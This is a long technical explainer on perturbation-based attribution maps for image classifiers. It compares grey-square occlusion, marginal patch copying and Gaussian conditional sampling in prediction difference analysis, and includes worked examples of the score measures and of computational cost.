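# Conditional and marginal sampling in perturbation-based attribution of neural network outputs to pixels

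## What it means to remove pixels from a network's input

Perturbation-based attribution methods are used to find which parts of an image a neural network's output depends on. The user removes a piece of the image, runs the network again and records how much the output changes. A large change means the piece mattered. An image network cannot run on an image with missing pixels, so the user has to replace them, and the result depends on the replacement. The two main options are random pixels chosen without regard to the rest of the image and random pixels chosen to fit it.

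### The network and the map

An image classifier turns an array of pixel values into a list of class probabilities. A typical early example, the network in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013), takes a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers, and outputs a probability for each of 1,000 object classes. The last of its eight layers first computes a raw score for each class, called a *logit*, which can be any real number. The *softmax* function then divides the exponential of each logit by the sum of all the exponentials, which gives positive numbers that add up to one. The values that the earlier layers compute are hidden activations. A *unit* is any single number the network computes, whether a hidden activation, a logit or a class probability.

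An *attribution map* is an array the size of the image that gives every pixel a score for its part in the value of one unit on one input. On the same photograph, the maps for "pomeranian" and "tennis ball" can differ completely, and a map for one photograph of a pomeranian may not apply to another. The map also depends on whether the unit is a logit or a softmax probability, because the softmax computes each class's probability from the logits of all the classes. A class can therefore lose probability when the evidence for it disappears or when a rival class gains. The scores describe how the network responds to the image, so if a classifier recognises balloons partly by the sky behind them, a good map gives the sky high scores even though it is not part of the balloon.

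There are two broad ways to compute such a map. Gradient-based methods use the partial derivative of the unit with respect to every pixel, which measures how the unit would respond to a tiny change in that pixel. A single backward pass through the network gives all the derivatives. Perturbation-based methods change the input and run the network again, at least once for every piece of the image, which takes far more computing. The distinction is loose, and *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) treats a gradient as an infinitely small perturbation. But a derivative describes the unit's response to images almost identical to the original, while removing a dog's face produces a different image, so someone has to choose what to put in the face's place.

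### Three ways to make a feature absent

Deleting a word from a sentence still leaves a sequence of words, but deleting a pixel from an image leaves a gap in the grid. A convolutional network cannot process a gap, because it slides small filters across the whole grid and multiplies the numbers at each position. Every position must therefore hold a number, and every number is a colour. Even black is ambiguous as a code for a missing pixel, because it is also the colour of a night sky and of many dogs. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, raise the same objection to the usual fillings (black, a random colour, noise, or a blurred copy of the region) and find no clear justification for treating any of them as neutral.

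This problem predates its application to images. In *Explaining Classifications For Individual Instances*, Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko (2008) asked how a classifier's prediction would change without the value of one input feature, and they proposed three strategies. Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017) review these strategies for deep networks in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*.

The simplest way to remove a feature is to mark it as unknown, which a few classifiers allow. Naive Bayes, for instance, multiplies one factor per feature, so it can leave out the factor for an unknown feature. A standard convolutional network has no equivalent operation.

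Another strategy is to retrain the classifier without the feature. This is feasible for a small table of data, and Štrumbelj and colleagues did it in 2009. For images it is impractical. Zeiler and Fergus needed around 12 days to train their network on one graphics card. A window of 10 by 10 pixels fits into a 224 by 224 image at 46,225 positions, so training a separate network for each position would take about 1,500 years on that card. Hardware has improved enormously since, but networks have also grown. Even with fast enough hardware, the predictions for the reduced inputs would come from separate models rather than the model under study, as Covert and colleagues observe.

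The remaining strategy is simulation, which leaves the network unchanged, fills the gap with a possible value, runs the network, repeats this with other possible values and averages the predictions. The reasoning is that someone who did not know a feature's value, but knew how probable each value was, would arrive at the same average. The network only needs to be able to run on complete images, and the method requires extra runs rather than extra training. Of the three strategies, it is the only practical one for a convolutional network.

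Vision transformers are a partial exception. They cut the image into square tiles, turn each tile into a vector (a token) that carries its position, and process the tokens as a set. One can drop a region's tokens and run the network on the rest, which is close to marking the region as unknown. Jain and colleagues did this with tiles of 16 by 16 pixels and found that the transformer mostly kept its original prediction, or moved to a related class, even without large parts of the image. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) recommends these networks for attribution work for the same reason. This method depends on the transformer architecture, so it cannot be used to produce maps for convolutional networks.

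Retraining can also be done once instead of thousands of times, by training a single network on images with random patches blacked out so that it learns to handle black patches in general. Jain and colleagues removed half the patches at random during training, and their convolutional network afterwards changed its predictions much less often under masking. However, the resulting map still describes the new network, not the old one.

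### The grey square, and what is wrong with it

The crudest way to simulate removing pixels is to replace them with a single value, without averaging over alternatives. Zeiler and Fergus (2014) slid a grey square over the image and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position, producing a heat map. In a photograph of a pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" fell sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the most probable label became "tennis ball". They took the drop as evidence that the network was locating the object and not just using the background.

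They also recorded the total activity of the most active feature map in the fifth layer, treating it as a kind of hidden unit. A feature map is the grid of activations that one filter produces across the image. The attribution map for this total did not always agree with the one for the class probability. In a picture of a car, the strongest feature map responded to the lettering on the bodywork, while the class probability depended most on the wheel. Neither attribution map is mistaken, because they describe different units.

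Grey is a reasonable guess at a neutral colour for this network, because Zeiler and Fergus subtract the average of the training images from every input, which puts a middling grey close to zero. But no photograph in the training set is likely to have had a flat grey square in the middle of it. An image with such a square is an *off-distribution input*, meaning an image unlike those on which the network trained, and nothing in the training determines how the network ought to respond to it. When the probability of "pomeranian" falls, part of the fall may be due to the missing face and part to the presence of a grey square, and the heat map cannot separate the two. (Zhou and colleagues, in 2014, used a patch of randomised pixel values instead, according to *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016). A patch of random noise is no more at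 home in a photograph than a grey one.)

Jain and colleagues measured how blacking out parts of an image affects the predictions of ResNet-50, a common convolutional network. With a random half of each image blacked out, its predictions concentrated on a few classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton, which fit the black chequered pattern better than the photographs. Once a quarter of the image was black, most new predictions had little to do with the original content. Masking the least important regions first did not prevent this. Jain and colleagues also tested LIME, a method that switches regions of an image off in many combinations and fits a simple linear model to the resulting predictions. When they filled the switched-off regions with eight different colours, the regions LIME ranked highest agreed between colours hardly more than random rankings would.

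These figures come from heavy masking, so they do not apply directly to a method that removes one small patch at a time. A 10 by 10 patch covers 0.2 per cent of a 224 by 224 image. But removing so small a patch usually has little effect, so even a slight disturbance from the filling could make up much of the score. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) still identifies distorted predictions on such synthetic inputs as a cause of unreliable attributions.

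### Marginal and conditional replacement

If a single fixed colour is arbitrary, one can instead draw many replacements from a probability distribution and average over them, but one must then choose the distribution. *A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks* (Zintgraf, Cohen and Welling, 2016) illustrates the difference between distributions with the example of a missing pixel in a clear blue sky.

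The *marginal distribution* of the pixel is the distribution of its values over images in general. Many photographs have something red at that position, so marginal sampling will sometimes put a red pixel into the blue sky. The *conditional distribution* is the distribution of the pixel's values given the remaining pixels. When everything around the missing pixel is blue sky, that pixel is nearly always blue too, so conditional sampling will rarely produce a red one.

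The same goes for whole patches. Marginal sampling might fill a gap in the sky with a piece of brick wall from another photograph. The piece is realistic by itself but does not fit its surroundings, so the composite is off-distribution for much the same reason as the grey square. Conditional sampling would fill the gap with more sky, or perhaps some cloud, and the composite could pass for a photograph.

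Conditional sampling also follows from the averaging argument. Someone who could see a pixel's surroundings but not its value would use those surroundings to judge how likely each possible value was. Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko used the marginal distribution instead because the conditional one quickly becomes unmanageable as the number of features grows. Marginal sampling only requires other images to copy pixel values from, whereas conditional sampling requires a model of how pixels depend on one another.

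Marginal sampling is more than an easily computed substitute for conditional sampling. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) points out that it has its own meaning as an intervention on the numbers that enter the model, regardless of what those numbers represent. On that reading, replacing a blue pixel in the sky with a red one is a legitimate experiment on the network, even if no camera would ever record the resulting image.

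### Two ways to test a map

Different replacements give different maps, and researchers commonly use two tests to judge which maps are better. The *deletion test* removes pixels in order of their scores, highest first, and measures how fast the output falls. A faster fall means the map has better identified the pixels on which the output depends. The *localisation test* measures the share of high scores that fall inside the bounding box, a rectangle that annotators have drawn around the labelled object. A larger share counts as a better result.

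Neither test avoids the difficulties above. The deletion test removes pixels, so it also has to replace them with something. Jain and colleagues ran a similar test, blacking out the top-scoring regions and counting how often the predicted class changed. For ResNet-50, they compared four sets of LIME scores: the network's own, those of a second ResNet-50 trained from a different random start, those of a vision transformer, and random ones. All four changed the predictions at about the same rate, so the test could not be used to distinguish the network's own scores from random ones. When they tested the transformer by dropping tokens instead of blacking them out, its own scores changed the predictions clearly more often than the others.

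The localisation test has a different weakness, since it relies on the assumption that the network uses the object. Zintgraf and colleagues note that their maps mark whatever the classifier uses to detect what is in the image, which can include the context. In their later paper, the map for AlexNet, an early convolutional network, put weight on the sky around a balloon. If AlexNet does use the sky, a map that shows this is correct, but the localisation test lowers its score.

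### From tables to images

Prediction difference analysis, the central method in this literature, scores a feature by comparing the prediction made with it to the average prediction when samples replace it. Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko presented it in 2008 for classifiers of tabular data, replacing one feature at a time with samples from its marginal distribution. In *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (2010), Štrumbelj and Kononenko count it as one of only two earlier methods they knew of that could explain a single prediction of any classifier. The 2016 preprint by Zintgraf, Cohen and Welling adapted it to deep networks by sampling replacements conditionally on the neighbouring pixels, removing patches instead of single pixels, and extending the scores to hidden units. The version published at ICLR in 2017, with Tameem Adel as an additional author,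 supersedes the preprint and adds experiments on brain scans of HIV patients. In Covert and colleagues' classification of 26 removal-based methods, prediction difference analysis differs from grey-square occlusion only in how it removes pixels.

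## From one removed patch to a map of scores

Prediction difference analysis works the same way whichever source of replacement pixels the user picks. Suppose the user has a sampler, a program that takes an image with a gap and returns one possible content for the gap each time it runs.

### Averaging over the replacements

Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko estimate the probability of a class c without patch i as

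p(c | rest) = Σ p(xᵢ | rest) × p(c | rest, xᵢ)

Here "rest" means the remaining pixels, xᵢ is one possible content of the gap, and the sum runs over all possible contents. The first factor is the probability of that content given the rest of the image, and the second is the classifier's probability for the class with that content in place. If a gap has a 70 per cent chance of containing a dog's face and a 30 per cent chance of containing a cushion, and the classifier gives "pomeranian" 0.9 with the face and 0.2 with the cushion, the average is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69.

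The full sum has too many terms to compute for an image. A colour patch of 10 by 10 pixels consists of 300 numbers, each with 256 possible values, so it has 256³⁰⁰ possible contents. The user instead draws S contents from the sampler and averages the S predictions. Probable contents are drawn more often, so the average needs no explicit weights.

The formula holds exactly for any joint distribution of images and labels, but in practice the sampler only approximates the distribution of the missing pixels, and the network only approximates the probability of the class. The average is guaranteed to equal the true probability only if both are exact. A bad sampler gives the wrong contents too much weight, a bad classifier gives wrong probabilities to average, and drawing more samples corrects neither error.

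Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2021), in *PredDiff*, require a calibrated classifier because the formula is valid only if the network's outputs are proper probabilities. A calibrated classifier's probabilities match observed frequencies, so 80 per cent of the images to which it gives 0.8 for some class belong to that class. They calibrate their network by temperature scaling, which divides every logit by the same number, the temperature, before the softmax. A temperature above one makes the network less confident without changing the order of the classes. With two classes and a temperature of 2, a probability of 0.999 becomes 0.969.

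But the formula requires more than calibration. A classifier that ignored the image and gave each of 1,000 equally common classes a probability of 0.001 would be perfectly calibrated. Its output would never change when a patch was removed, even though the true probability of the class would change.

Calibration matters when someone reads a score as an amount of evidence about what the picture shows. A user who only wants to know how the network behaves can ignore it, because the average is then just the network's mean output over a set of altered images, which exists for any network. Zintgraf and colleagues rely on this when they extend the method to hidden units, whose values are not probabilities. Their score for a hidden unit, the *activation difference*, is the unit's value on the original image minus its average value over the replacements. The same score works for logits.

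### Three scores for the same fall

Suppose the classifier gives a class a probability of 0.9 on the intact image and 0.6 on average after the patch is removed. The simplest score is the *probability difference*, 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.30. Blücher and colleagues use the *log-probability difference*, log₂ 0.9 − log₂ 0.6, which is 0.58 bits. The *weight of evidence*, which Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko proposed and Zintgraf and colleagues kept, compares odds instead of probabilities. A class with probability p has odds of p/(1 − p), so the odds fall from 9 to 1.5, and the score is log₂ 9 − log₂ 1.5 = 2.58 bits.

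| Fall in probability | Probability difference | Log-probability difference | Weight of evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 to 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.58 bits | 2.58 bits |
| 0.4 to 0.1 | 0.30 | 2.00 bits | 2.58 bits |
| 0.9999 to 0.999 | 0.0009 | 0.001 bits | 3.32 bits |
| 0.01 to 0.001 | 0.009 | 3.32 bits | 3.33 bits |

When a classifier's predicted probability falls from 0.9999 to 0.999, it becomes ten times as likely to be wrong. Of these scores, only the weight of evidence is large for this change. The first two rows have the same weight of evidence because the score is symmetric between a class and its alternatives, and a fall from 0.4 to 0.1 for one class is a rise from 0.6 to 0.9 for all the others combined.

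For one class on one image, all the scores in the table rank the patches in the same order, because the prediction on the intact image is the same for every patch and each score rises as the average prediction after removal falls. The scores differ only in how far apart they place the patches. Wei, Chang and colleagues report in *Explain Black-box Image Classifications Using Superpixel-based Interpretation* that the weight of evidence generally gives a map with more contrast than the probability difference. The choice of score matters more when someone compares scores between images or adds them up.

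Blücher and colleagues argue for the log-probability difference because of how it adds up across patches. If two patches contribute independently, the score for removing both should equal the sum of the scores for removing each, and any discrepancy counts as an interaction. They define two patches as non-interacting if, given the class and the rest of the image, the content of one gives no information about the content of the other. Under suitable conditions, Bayes' rule then turns the class probability into a product with one factor per patch, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum. They conclude that the log-probability difference assigns no interaction to such patches, while the other two scores do.

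The argument is strongest in cases like the following. Suppose a classifier has four equally common classes: brown dog, white dog, brown cat and white cat. One patch shows only the colour and raises the probability of "brown" to 90 per cent, and another shows only the species and raises the probability of "dog" to 90 per cent. The probability of "brown dog" is 0.81 with both patches, 0.45 with one and 0.25 with neither. Removing either patch lowers the log-probability by 0.85 bits, and removing both lowers it by 1.70 bits, which is the sum of the separate effects. The other two measures are not additive here. The probability difference is 0.36 for each patch and 0.56 for both, and the weight of evidence is 2.38 bits for each and 3.68 bits for both.

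But colour and species in the example are independent even when the class is unknown, and parts of a photograph often are not. A dog's ear, for instance, makes a dog's tail more likely. Suppose that dogs and cats are equally common, that the ear looks dog-like on 80 per cent of dogs and 20 per cent of cats, that the same is true of the tail, and that the two are independent once the animal is known. The odds of "dog" are 16 to 1 when both are visible and look dog-like, 4 to 1 when only one of them is visible and 1 to 1 when neither is. Now the weight of evidence adds up exactly, at 2 bits for each part and 4 bits for both, but the log-probability difference does not, at 0.23 bits for each and 0.91 for both.

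Blücher and colleagues address the problem by drawing the contents of the two patches separately, as if they were independent. In the dog and cat example, this raises the log-probability difference to 0.39 bits for each patch. The sum is still less than 0.91 because the classifier's probabilities still reflect the link between ears and tails. The case for the log-probability difference is therefore good when the patches are independent, but weaker than Blücher and colleagues suggest when they are not. With two classes and an exact sampler, the weight of evidence does better on the same test.

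### Averages, logarithms and probabilities near one

The score also depends on whether one averages before or after taking logarithms. Suppose two replacements give probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5. Their average is 0.7, which has log odds of 1.22 bits. Averaging the log odds of each sample (3.17 bits and 0 bits) instead gives 1.58 bits. If the probability on the intact image is 0.9, the weight of evidence is 1.95 bits with averaged probabilities and 1.58 bits with averaged log odds. The formula requires averaging probabilities, so a program that averages logits and converts them at the end gives a different score, even with identical samples.

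The log odds are infinite if the classifier outputs exactly 0, or if rounding turns its output into exactly 1. Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko avoid this with the *Laplace correction*, which Zintgraf and colleagues and Blücher and colleagues also use. It replaces every probability p with (pN + 1)/(N + K), where N is the number of training examples and K the number of classes. The formula makes most sense for a classifier that estimates probabilities by counting, because it is equivalent to adding one imaginary example of each class to the N real ones. R-universe's *Explanation of Predictions for Classification and Regression Models*, a software manual for the original method, explains that the correction moves probabilities away from 0 and 1 and towards equal values, and that this effect weakens as N grows.

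With 1,000 classes this push is lopsided, because the correction adds one imaginary example for the class and 999 against it. ImageNet, the set of labelled photographs most of these networks were trained on, has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes. With that many images, a probability of 0.9999 corresponds to 128 images against the class, and 0.999 to 1,280. The correction raises these counts to 1,127 and 2,279, so the second is only about twice the first instead of ten times. The weight of evidence for a fall from 0.9999 to 0.999 therefore shrinks from 3.3 bits to about 1.0. A fall from 0.9 to 0.6 still scores 2.58 bits, and a fall from 0.001 to 0.0001 still scores 3.3.

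So the correction mainly weakens the map for images that the network classifies with high confidence. It keeps the order of the patches within one image but can mislead anyone who compares maps. Two networks with identical outputs would get different scores if one had trained on more images. With 128 million images instead of 1.28 million, the fall from 0.9999 to 0.999 would score 3.2 bits. There is no good reason for this difference, because a softmax output is not calculated from a count of training images. Temperature scaling reduces the problem by making extreme outputs rarer, and Blücher and colleagues regard it as the natural remedy.

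### The sliding window

A single score measures how much one patch matters. To score every pixel, Zintgraf and colleagues move a square window across the image. Their algorithm has three settings: the width k of the window, the number S of samples per position, and the width of a larger patch around the window that the sampler takes into account.

1. Run the network on the intact image and record the probability of the class.
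2. Place the window in a corner of the image. Draw a content for it from the sampler, paste it in, run the network and add the resulting probability to a running sum. Do this S times and divide the sum by S.
3. Compute the weight of evidence from the recorded probability and this average. Add it to the totals of all the pixels in the window, and add one to a separate count for each of them.
4. Move the window by one pixel and repeat steps 2 and 3 until it has visited every position.
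5. Divide each pixel's total by its count.

Dividing by the counts is necessary because the windows overlap unevenly. With k = 10, a pixel in the middle of the image lies in 100 windows, but a pixel in the corner lies in only one. Without the division, the centre of every map would look more important than the edges.

A pixel's score is therefore the average effect of removing each patch that contains it, which is not the same as the effect of removing the pixel alone. Suppose one pixel alone determined the classification. Its immediate neighbour would share 90 of its 100 patches and so would get 90 per cent of its score. The map would show the decisive pixel as a blurred square 19 pixels wide. This blurring colours some of the background close to an object, and readers should allow for it when interpreting single pixels.

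With ten samples at each of the 46,225 window positions (215 × 215), one map takes 462,250 runs of the network, plus one on the intact image. In general, with S samples per position and a window k pixels wide, an image n pixels wide needs S(n − k + 1)² runs, so doubling the image's width roughly quadruples the number of runs.

In 2017 this took Zintgraf and colleagues an average of 20 minutes per image for AlexNet, 30 minutes for GoogLeNet and 70 minutes for the 16-layer VGG network, all on a graphics card. In their 2016 preprint, which used 20 samples, the same networks had taken half an hour, one hour and five hours. Zhou and Kainz (2018), in *Efficient Image Evidence Analysis of CNN Classification Results*, timed the network runs and the sampling separately. On a Tesla K80 graphics card, VGG needed 3.3 seconds for a batch of 160 images, which they extrapolated to 172 minutes for one map.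 Drawing the samples took about five more minutes on an ordinary processor. Their total of 501,760 runs is slightly too high because it assumes one window for every pixel, including windows that would extend past the image's edge.

These times reflect the hardware and software of the 2010s, but the number of runs does not depend on either. The runs are independent of one another, so a user with several graphics cards can do them in parallel.

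### The width of the window

Zintgraf and colleagues chose patches because they expected that removing a single pixel would not affect a network's output. When they tried k = 1 on AlexNet, they were surprised that removing one pixel had a measurable effect. But they could make little sense of which pixels in the resulting map counted for the class and which against it. In the 2016 version, the 5 per cent of pixels with the largest scores at k = 1 lay more on the outlines of objects than in their interiors.

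Wider windows made the maps smoother and easier to read, but windows that were too wide blurred them. Zintgraf and colleagues chose k = 10 by eye as a compromise for ImageNet photographs. The best width depends on the images. The same group used windows 3 voxels wide for brain scans, and Zhou and Kainz preferred 4 by 4 pixels for MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits.

Zintgraf and colleagues report that smoothing the map for a narrow window does not produce the map for a wide one. If the network can recover the content of one missing pixel from its neighbours, all the single-pixel scores in an eye can be small even though removing the whole eye has a large effect, and smoothing the small scores cannot produce the large one. A map therefore measures the effect of removing patches of a particular size, and a publication that shows one should state the size.

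### The noise that ten samples leave

Zintgraf and colleagues used only ten samples to estimate an average over the many possible contents of a patch, because they saw no significant difference with more. Zhou and Kainz, however, fixed one window on a randomly chosen image and found that the estimated probability fluctuated strongly when they drew few samples.

The overlap between the windows partly explains how both can be right. Suppose the replacements at some position give a probability of 0.9 half the time and 0.5 the other half. The average of ten draws will typically miss the true value of 0.7 by about 0.06, which changes the weight of evidence by roughly 0.4 bits on a score of 1.95. Zhou and Kainz saw this kind of error at a single window. But the score of a pixel in the middle of the image is an average over 100 windows, each with its own ten draws. If the errors are independent,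 the error in the pixel's score is about a tenth as large, or 0.04 bits.

Pixels in the corners get little of this benefit. Neighbouring pixels also share most of their windows and hence most of their errors, so the remaining noise forms smooth patches about as wide as the window. A reader can easily mistake a faint patch for a real feature of the map.

Blücher and colleagues estimate the size of the error by bootstrapping. They draw repeatedly, with replacement, from the predictions they already have for a patch, recompute the score each time and see how much it varies. This gives a confidence interval without running the network again. Drawing more samples is also practical for a small network. On MNIST they drew 600 for each patch of 4 by 4 pixels, and a map took less than 30 seconds on an ordinary processor.

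### Fewer patches

The most direct way to save time is to remove fewer patches. Wei and colleagues (2018) divide the image into superpixels, which are connected groups of pixels with similar colours. They remove one superpixel at a time and fill it with a single colour drawn from the image's colours. Their default is 200 superpixels with ten samples each, so the network runs about 2,000 times instead of 462,250.

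With GoogLeNet on a Titan X graphics card, Wei and colleagues' method took about 3 minutes per image, compared with about 30 for the sliding window. It was only about ten times faster, although it needed over two hundred times fewer runs of the network. They do not explain the discrepancy. One likely reason is that their program ran the network on few images at a time, in which case a better implementation could be much faster.

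They also varied the settings on ResNet-101, a deeper relative of ResNet-50. Increasing the number of superpixels from 100 to 400 added detail but also noise, while increasing the number of samples from 10 to 40 hardly changed the map. Because superpixels do not overlap, each score depends on only its own ten draws when 10 samples are used. The small effect of adding samples is therefore somewhat reassuring, but it was judged by eye on a single picture.

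Wei and colleagues consider their maps more plausible than those of the sliding window because the coloured regions coincide with visible parts of the scene. In a photograph of a starfish, the high scores neatly cover the animal's body. But the segmentation guarantees much of this match. Every pixel in a superpixel gets the same score, and superpixel borders follow the edges in the photograph, so the map will have clean outlines whatever the network does. The sliding window gives blurrier edges, but they are not set by a segmentation of the photograph.

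Superpixels have a practical advantage for someone with a specific question. In a photograph that the network classified as "pirate ship", Wei and colleagues selected the hull and then the mast, and found a larger score for the hull. Such a query, covering two to four superpixels, took 30 seconds to 3 minutes. Removing several superpixels together also measures their joint effect, which can't be calculated by adding their separate scores.

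### One run per window

Zhou and Kainz kept the sliding window but dropped the repeated samples. They fill each window once, with the average of all the contents the sampler might produce, and run the network once on the result. For k = 10, this takes 46,225 runs instead of 462,250, and they measured a roughly tenfold speed-up.

The output for an average image is not, in general, the average of the outputs. Zhou and Kainz justify substituting the first for the second in stages, working backwards from the end of the network. They first replace the average of the probabilities with a normalised geometric mean, which is the same as averaging the logits and then applying the softmax. For a classifier with two classes and samples of 0.9 and 0.5, this gives 0.75 instead of 0.7. They then move the averaging down through the network, one layer at a time, until it reaches the pixels. This makes no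 difference for convolutions and other linear layers, but it introduces an error at layers that set negative values to zero or keep only the largest of several values. Zhou and Kainz show that the bound on this error grows with the variance of the layer's inputs, so the approximation should be good where replacing the patch changes the activations only slightly.

They tested the single run on AlexNet by comparing it with an average over 500 samples, using 200 random images and one fixed window position. The two probabilities were almost identical for more than half of the images. This is a fairly easy test, because most patches have little influence on the output, so almost any two estimates will agree for them. The patches that matter for a map are the ones that change the prediction substantially, and the activations also vary most for those patches. A small error in probability can also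 be a large error in bits when the probability is close to one.

Zhou and Kainz then compared their maps for VGG with the original method's on five photographs, and theirs were cleaner. In a picture of a woman in a swimsuit, the original method gave its highest scores to a stretch of wall, and the new method did not. When they filled the windows with the average of ten sampled patches instead of the exact average, the high scores on the wall returned. They concluded that the difference in shape between the maps came mainly from the original method's sampling.

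That conclusion is probably right, but more samples would not necessarily remove the wall from the map, because the fault may lie in the contents that the sampler produces. The average of all plausible contents for a gap in a plain wall is very close to plain wall, so filling the gap with it hardly changes the image. A single sample contains random variations absent from the wall, and if the network responds to these in much the same way each time, the wall will get a high score however many samples the user draws. An average of ten samples keeps some of this variation, which would explain why the wall came back.

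The drawback of the faster method is that it again uses a single filling for each window, as with the grey square, although the filling now depends on the surroundings. Blücher and colleagues regard methods with one filling per patch as one-sample approximations that the averaging formula does not support, and call them potentially unreliable. Zhou and Kainz also tried a version that needs even less computation. It estimates the effect of each filling from the gradient, with only one forward and one backward pass for the whole map. It picked out some of the important features, but they found the maps too noisy to interpret.

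## Marginal and conditional sampling of the missing pixels

The averaging formula weights each possible content of a gap by p(xᵢ | rest), the probability of that content given the remaining pixels. Nobody knows this distribution for photographs, so a sampler must approximate it. Marginal sampling ignores the remaining pixels, while conditional sampling, as Zintgraf and colleagues introduced it, uses a narrow strip of them around the gap.

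### Copying patches from other photographs

Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko assume that the missing feature is independent of all the others, which simplifies the formula to

p(c | rest) ≈ Σ p(xᵢ) × p(c | rest, xᵢ)

Only the weights differ from the exact version. The classifier still receives the rest of the image along with each set of values for the missing pixels, so the surrounding pixels still affect every prediction, but they no longer affect which values are filled in.

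Drawing from the marginal distribution p(xᵢ) requires no model, because the values a feature takes across a data set are already a sample from it. Zintgraf and colleagues extend this to patches by copying the 10 by 10 pixel square at the same position in other photographs. The pixels in a copied square fit each other because they come from one photograph, but they usually don't fit their new surroundings.

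Since the squares come from the same position, this sampler does use one fact about the gap, its location. A gap near the top of the image will receive more sky than one near the bottom.

### Conditioning on a rim

An exact conditional sampler would take account of all the other 50,076 pixels in a 224 by 224 image. Zintgraf and colleagues replace them with a few nearby ones:

p(xᵢ | rest) ≈ p(xᵢ | rim)

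The rim is the part of an l by l square that lies outside the k by k window within it. With their usual settings of k = 10 and l = 14, the rim is two pixels wide.

The approximation assumes that a pixel in a photograph depends mostly on nearby pixels, so ignoring distant ones loses little. It also assumes that the relation between a pixel and its neighbours is the same everywhere in the image. The second assumption saves a lot of work because a single model of small patches is then enough for every position, as Zintgraf and colleagues point out in the workshop version of their 2016 paper.

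The locality assumption is reasonable for colour and brightness but weaker for objects. If one eye of a dog is missing, the other eye is good evidence of what belongs in the gap, but it may be 60 pixels away. Zhou and Kainz object that similar patches can mean different things in different contexts, which a local model cannot take into account. In their experiments on photographs, they used an outer square of 18 by 18 pixels, with a rim four pixels wide. This more than doubles the number of observed values but would still leave out the dog's other eye.

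The assumption about position fails when the images are aligned with each other. Zintgraf and colleagues' brain scans were aligned, because they had mapped every scan to a standard space, where the same coordinates correspond to roughly the same part of the brain. For these scans they also tried dividing the volume into a grid of 20 by 20 by 20 cells and conditioning on the cell as well as on the rim. They found the resulting maps slightly easier to interpret.

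### The Gaussian sampler

Conditioning on the rim still requires a probability model of small patches. Zintgraf and colleagues chose the *multivariate normal* or *Gaussian* distribution, which describes a list of numbers by the mean of each number and the covariance of each pair, a measure of how strongly the two vary together. A colour patch of 14 by 14 pixels has 588 numbers, so the model has 588 means and 173,166 distinct variances and covariances. For the 2016 version, Zintgraf and colleagues estimated these values from about 25,000 patches of ImageNet photographs.

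To fill a window, the program goes through the following steps. The formulas are the standard ones for any Gaussian distribution.

1. Place the 14 by 14 square so that the window lies as close to its centre as possible. Of the 588 values, 300 are missing and the other 288 form the rim.
2. Split the model accordingly. The means separate into μₘ for the missing values and μᵣ for the rim. The covariances separate into Σₘₘ (among the missing values), Σᵣᵣ (among the rim values), Σₘᵣ (between the two groups) and its transpose Σᵣₘ.
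3. Compute the conditional mean from the observed rim values r: M = μₘ + Σₘᵣ Σᵣᵣ⁻¹ (r − μᵣ).
4. Compute the conditional covariance: C = Σₘₘ − Σₘᵣ Σᵣᵣ⁻¹ Σᵣₘ.
5. Find a triangular matrix L for which L Lᵀ = C, draw 300 independent numbers z from the standard normal distribution, and paste M + Lz into the window.

Step 3 is a linear regression. The difference r − μᵣ measures how this rim departs from an average one, and the matrix Σₘᵣ Σᵣᵣ⁻¹ converts that departure into the best linear prediction of each missing value. For example, a bluer rim than usual gives a bluer prediction. The covariance C in step 4 describes the variation that the regression doesn't explain.

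Step 5 adds a random amount of that variation to the prediction. Zhou and Kainz describe the usual method, which obtains L by Cholesky decomposition. Multiplying the random numbers by L gives them the right correlations, so that neighbouring pixels in the filling tend to deviate in the same direction. Without this multiplication, the filling would look like television static. Their faster method skips the random part and uses M as the filling.

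Most of the computation needs doing only once, because the regression weights, C and L depend on where the window lies within the square but not on the photograph. There are 25 possible placements, since the square can extend zero to four pixels beyond the window on the left and zero to four at the top. Away from the image borders, the window is always in the middle of the square. In a corner of the image, the rim becomes an L-shaped band, four pixels wide, along two sides of the window. Once the program has stored the matrices for these placements, only r changes from one window to the next.

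The formula for C does not contain r, which is a serious limitation because the sampler adds the same amount of random variation to a gap in a cloudless sky as to a gap in a hedge. That amount is an average over all kinds of patches, so it is too much for the sky and too little for the hedge. This is likely one reason the original method gave high scores to a plain wall in Zhou and Kainz's picture of a woman in a swimsuit.

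The prediction is also linear, so if the rim shows sky on the left and a roof on the right, M changes gradually from one colour to the other, whereas a photograph would have a sharp edge somewhere. A normal distribution is unbounded, so a draw can also contain values below 0 or above 255, which don't correspond to any colour. Zhou and Kainz conclude that the Gaussian is easy to compute but a poor model of natural images. Zintgraf and colleagues themselves call it simple and expect better results from more sophisticated generative models. Others later tried one such kind, neural inpainting models.

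### The middle of the gap

A rim of observed pixels constrains the missing pixels next to it much more than those in the middle of the window, because correlation falls with distance. In a 10 by 10 window, the pixels at the centre are five steps from the nearest observed pixel.

Suppose that every pixel in a row has a standard deviation of 1 and that pixels d steps apart have a correlation of 0.95^d. Given the observed pixels at both ends of a ten-pixel gap, a pixel at the edge of the gap has a standard deviation of 0.30, and a pixel in the middle has one of 0.52. In a 30-pixel gap, the middle has a standard deviation of 0.81, which is not far from its value of 1 under marginal sampling.

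Widening the rim does not help in this example, because the nearest observed pixel on each side already provides all the available information about the gap. In real photographs, the rim is more informative because it also has pixels above and below the gap, and a wider rim includes more of the surrounding texture. But conditional sampling with a wide window still becomes more like marginal sampling towards the centre.

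The brain scans were an easier case because Zintgraf and colleagues used a 3×3×3-voxel window inside a 7×7×7 cube. The 316 observed values constrained 27 missing ones, and every missing voxel was within two steps of an observed one.

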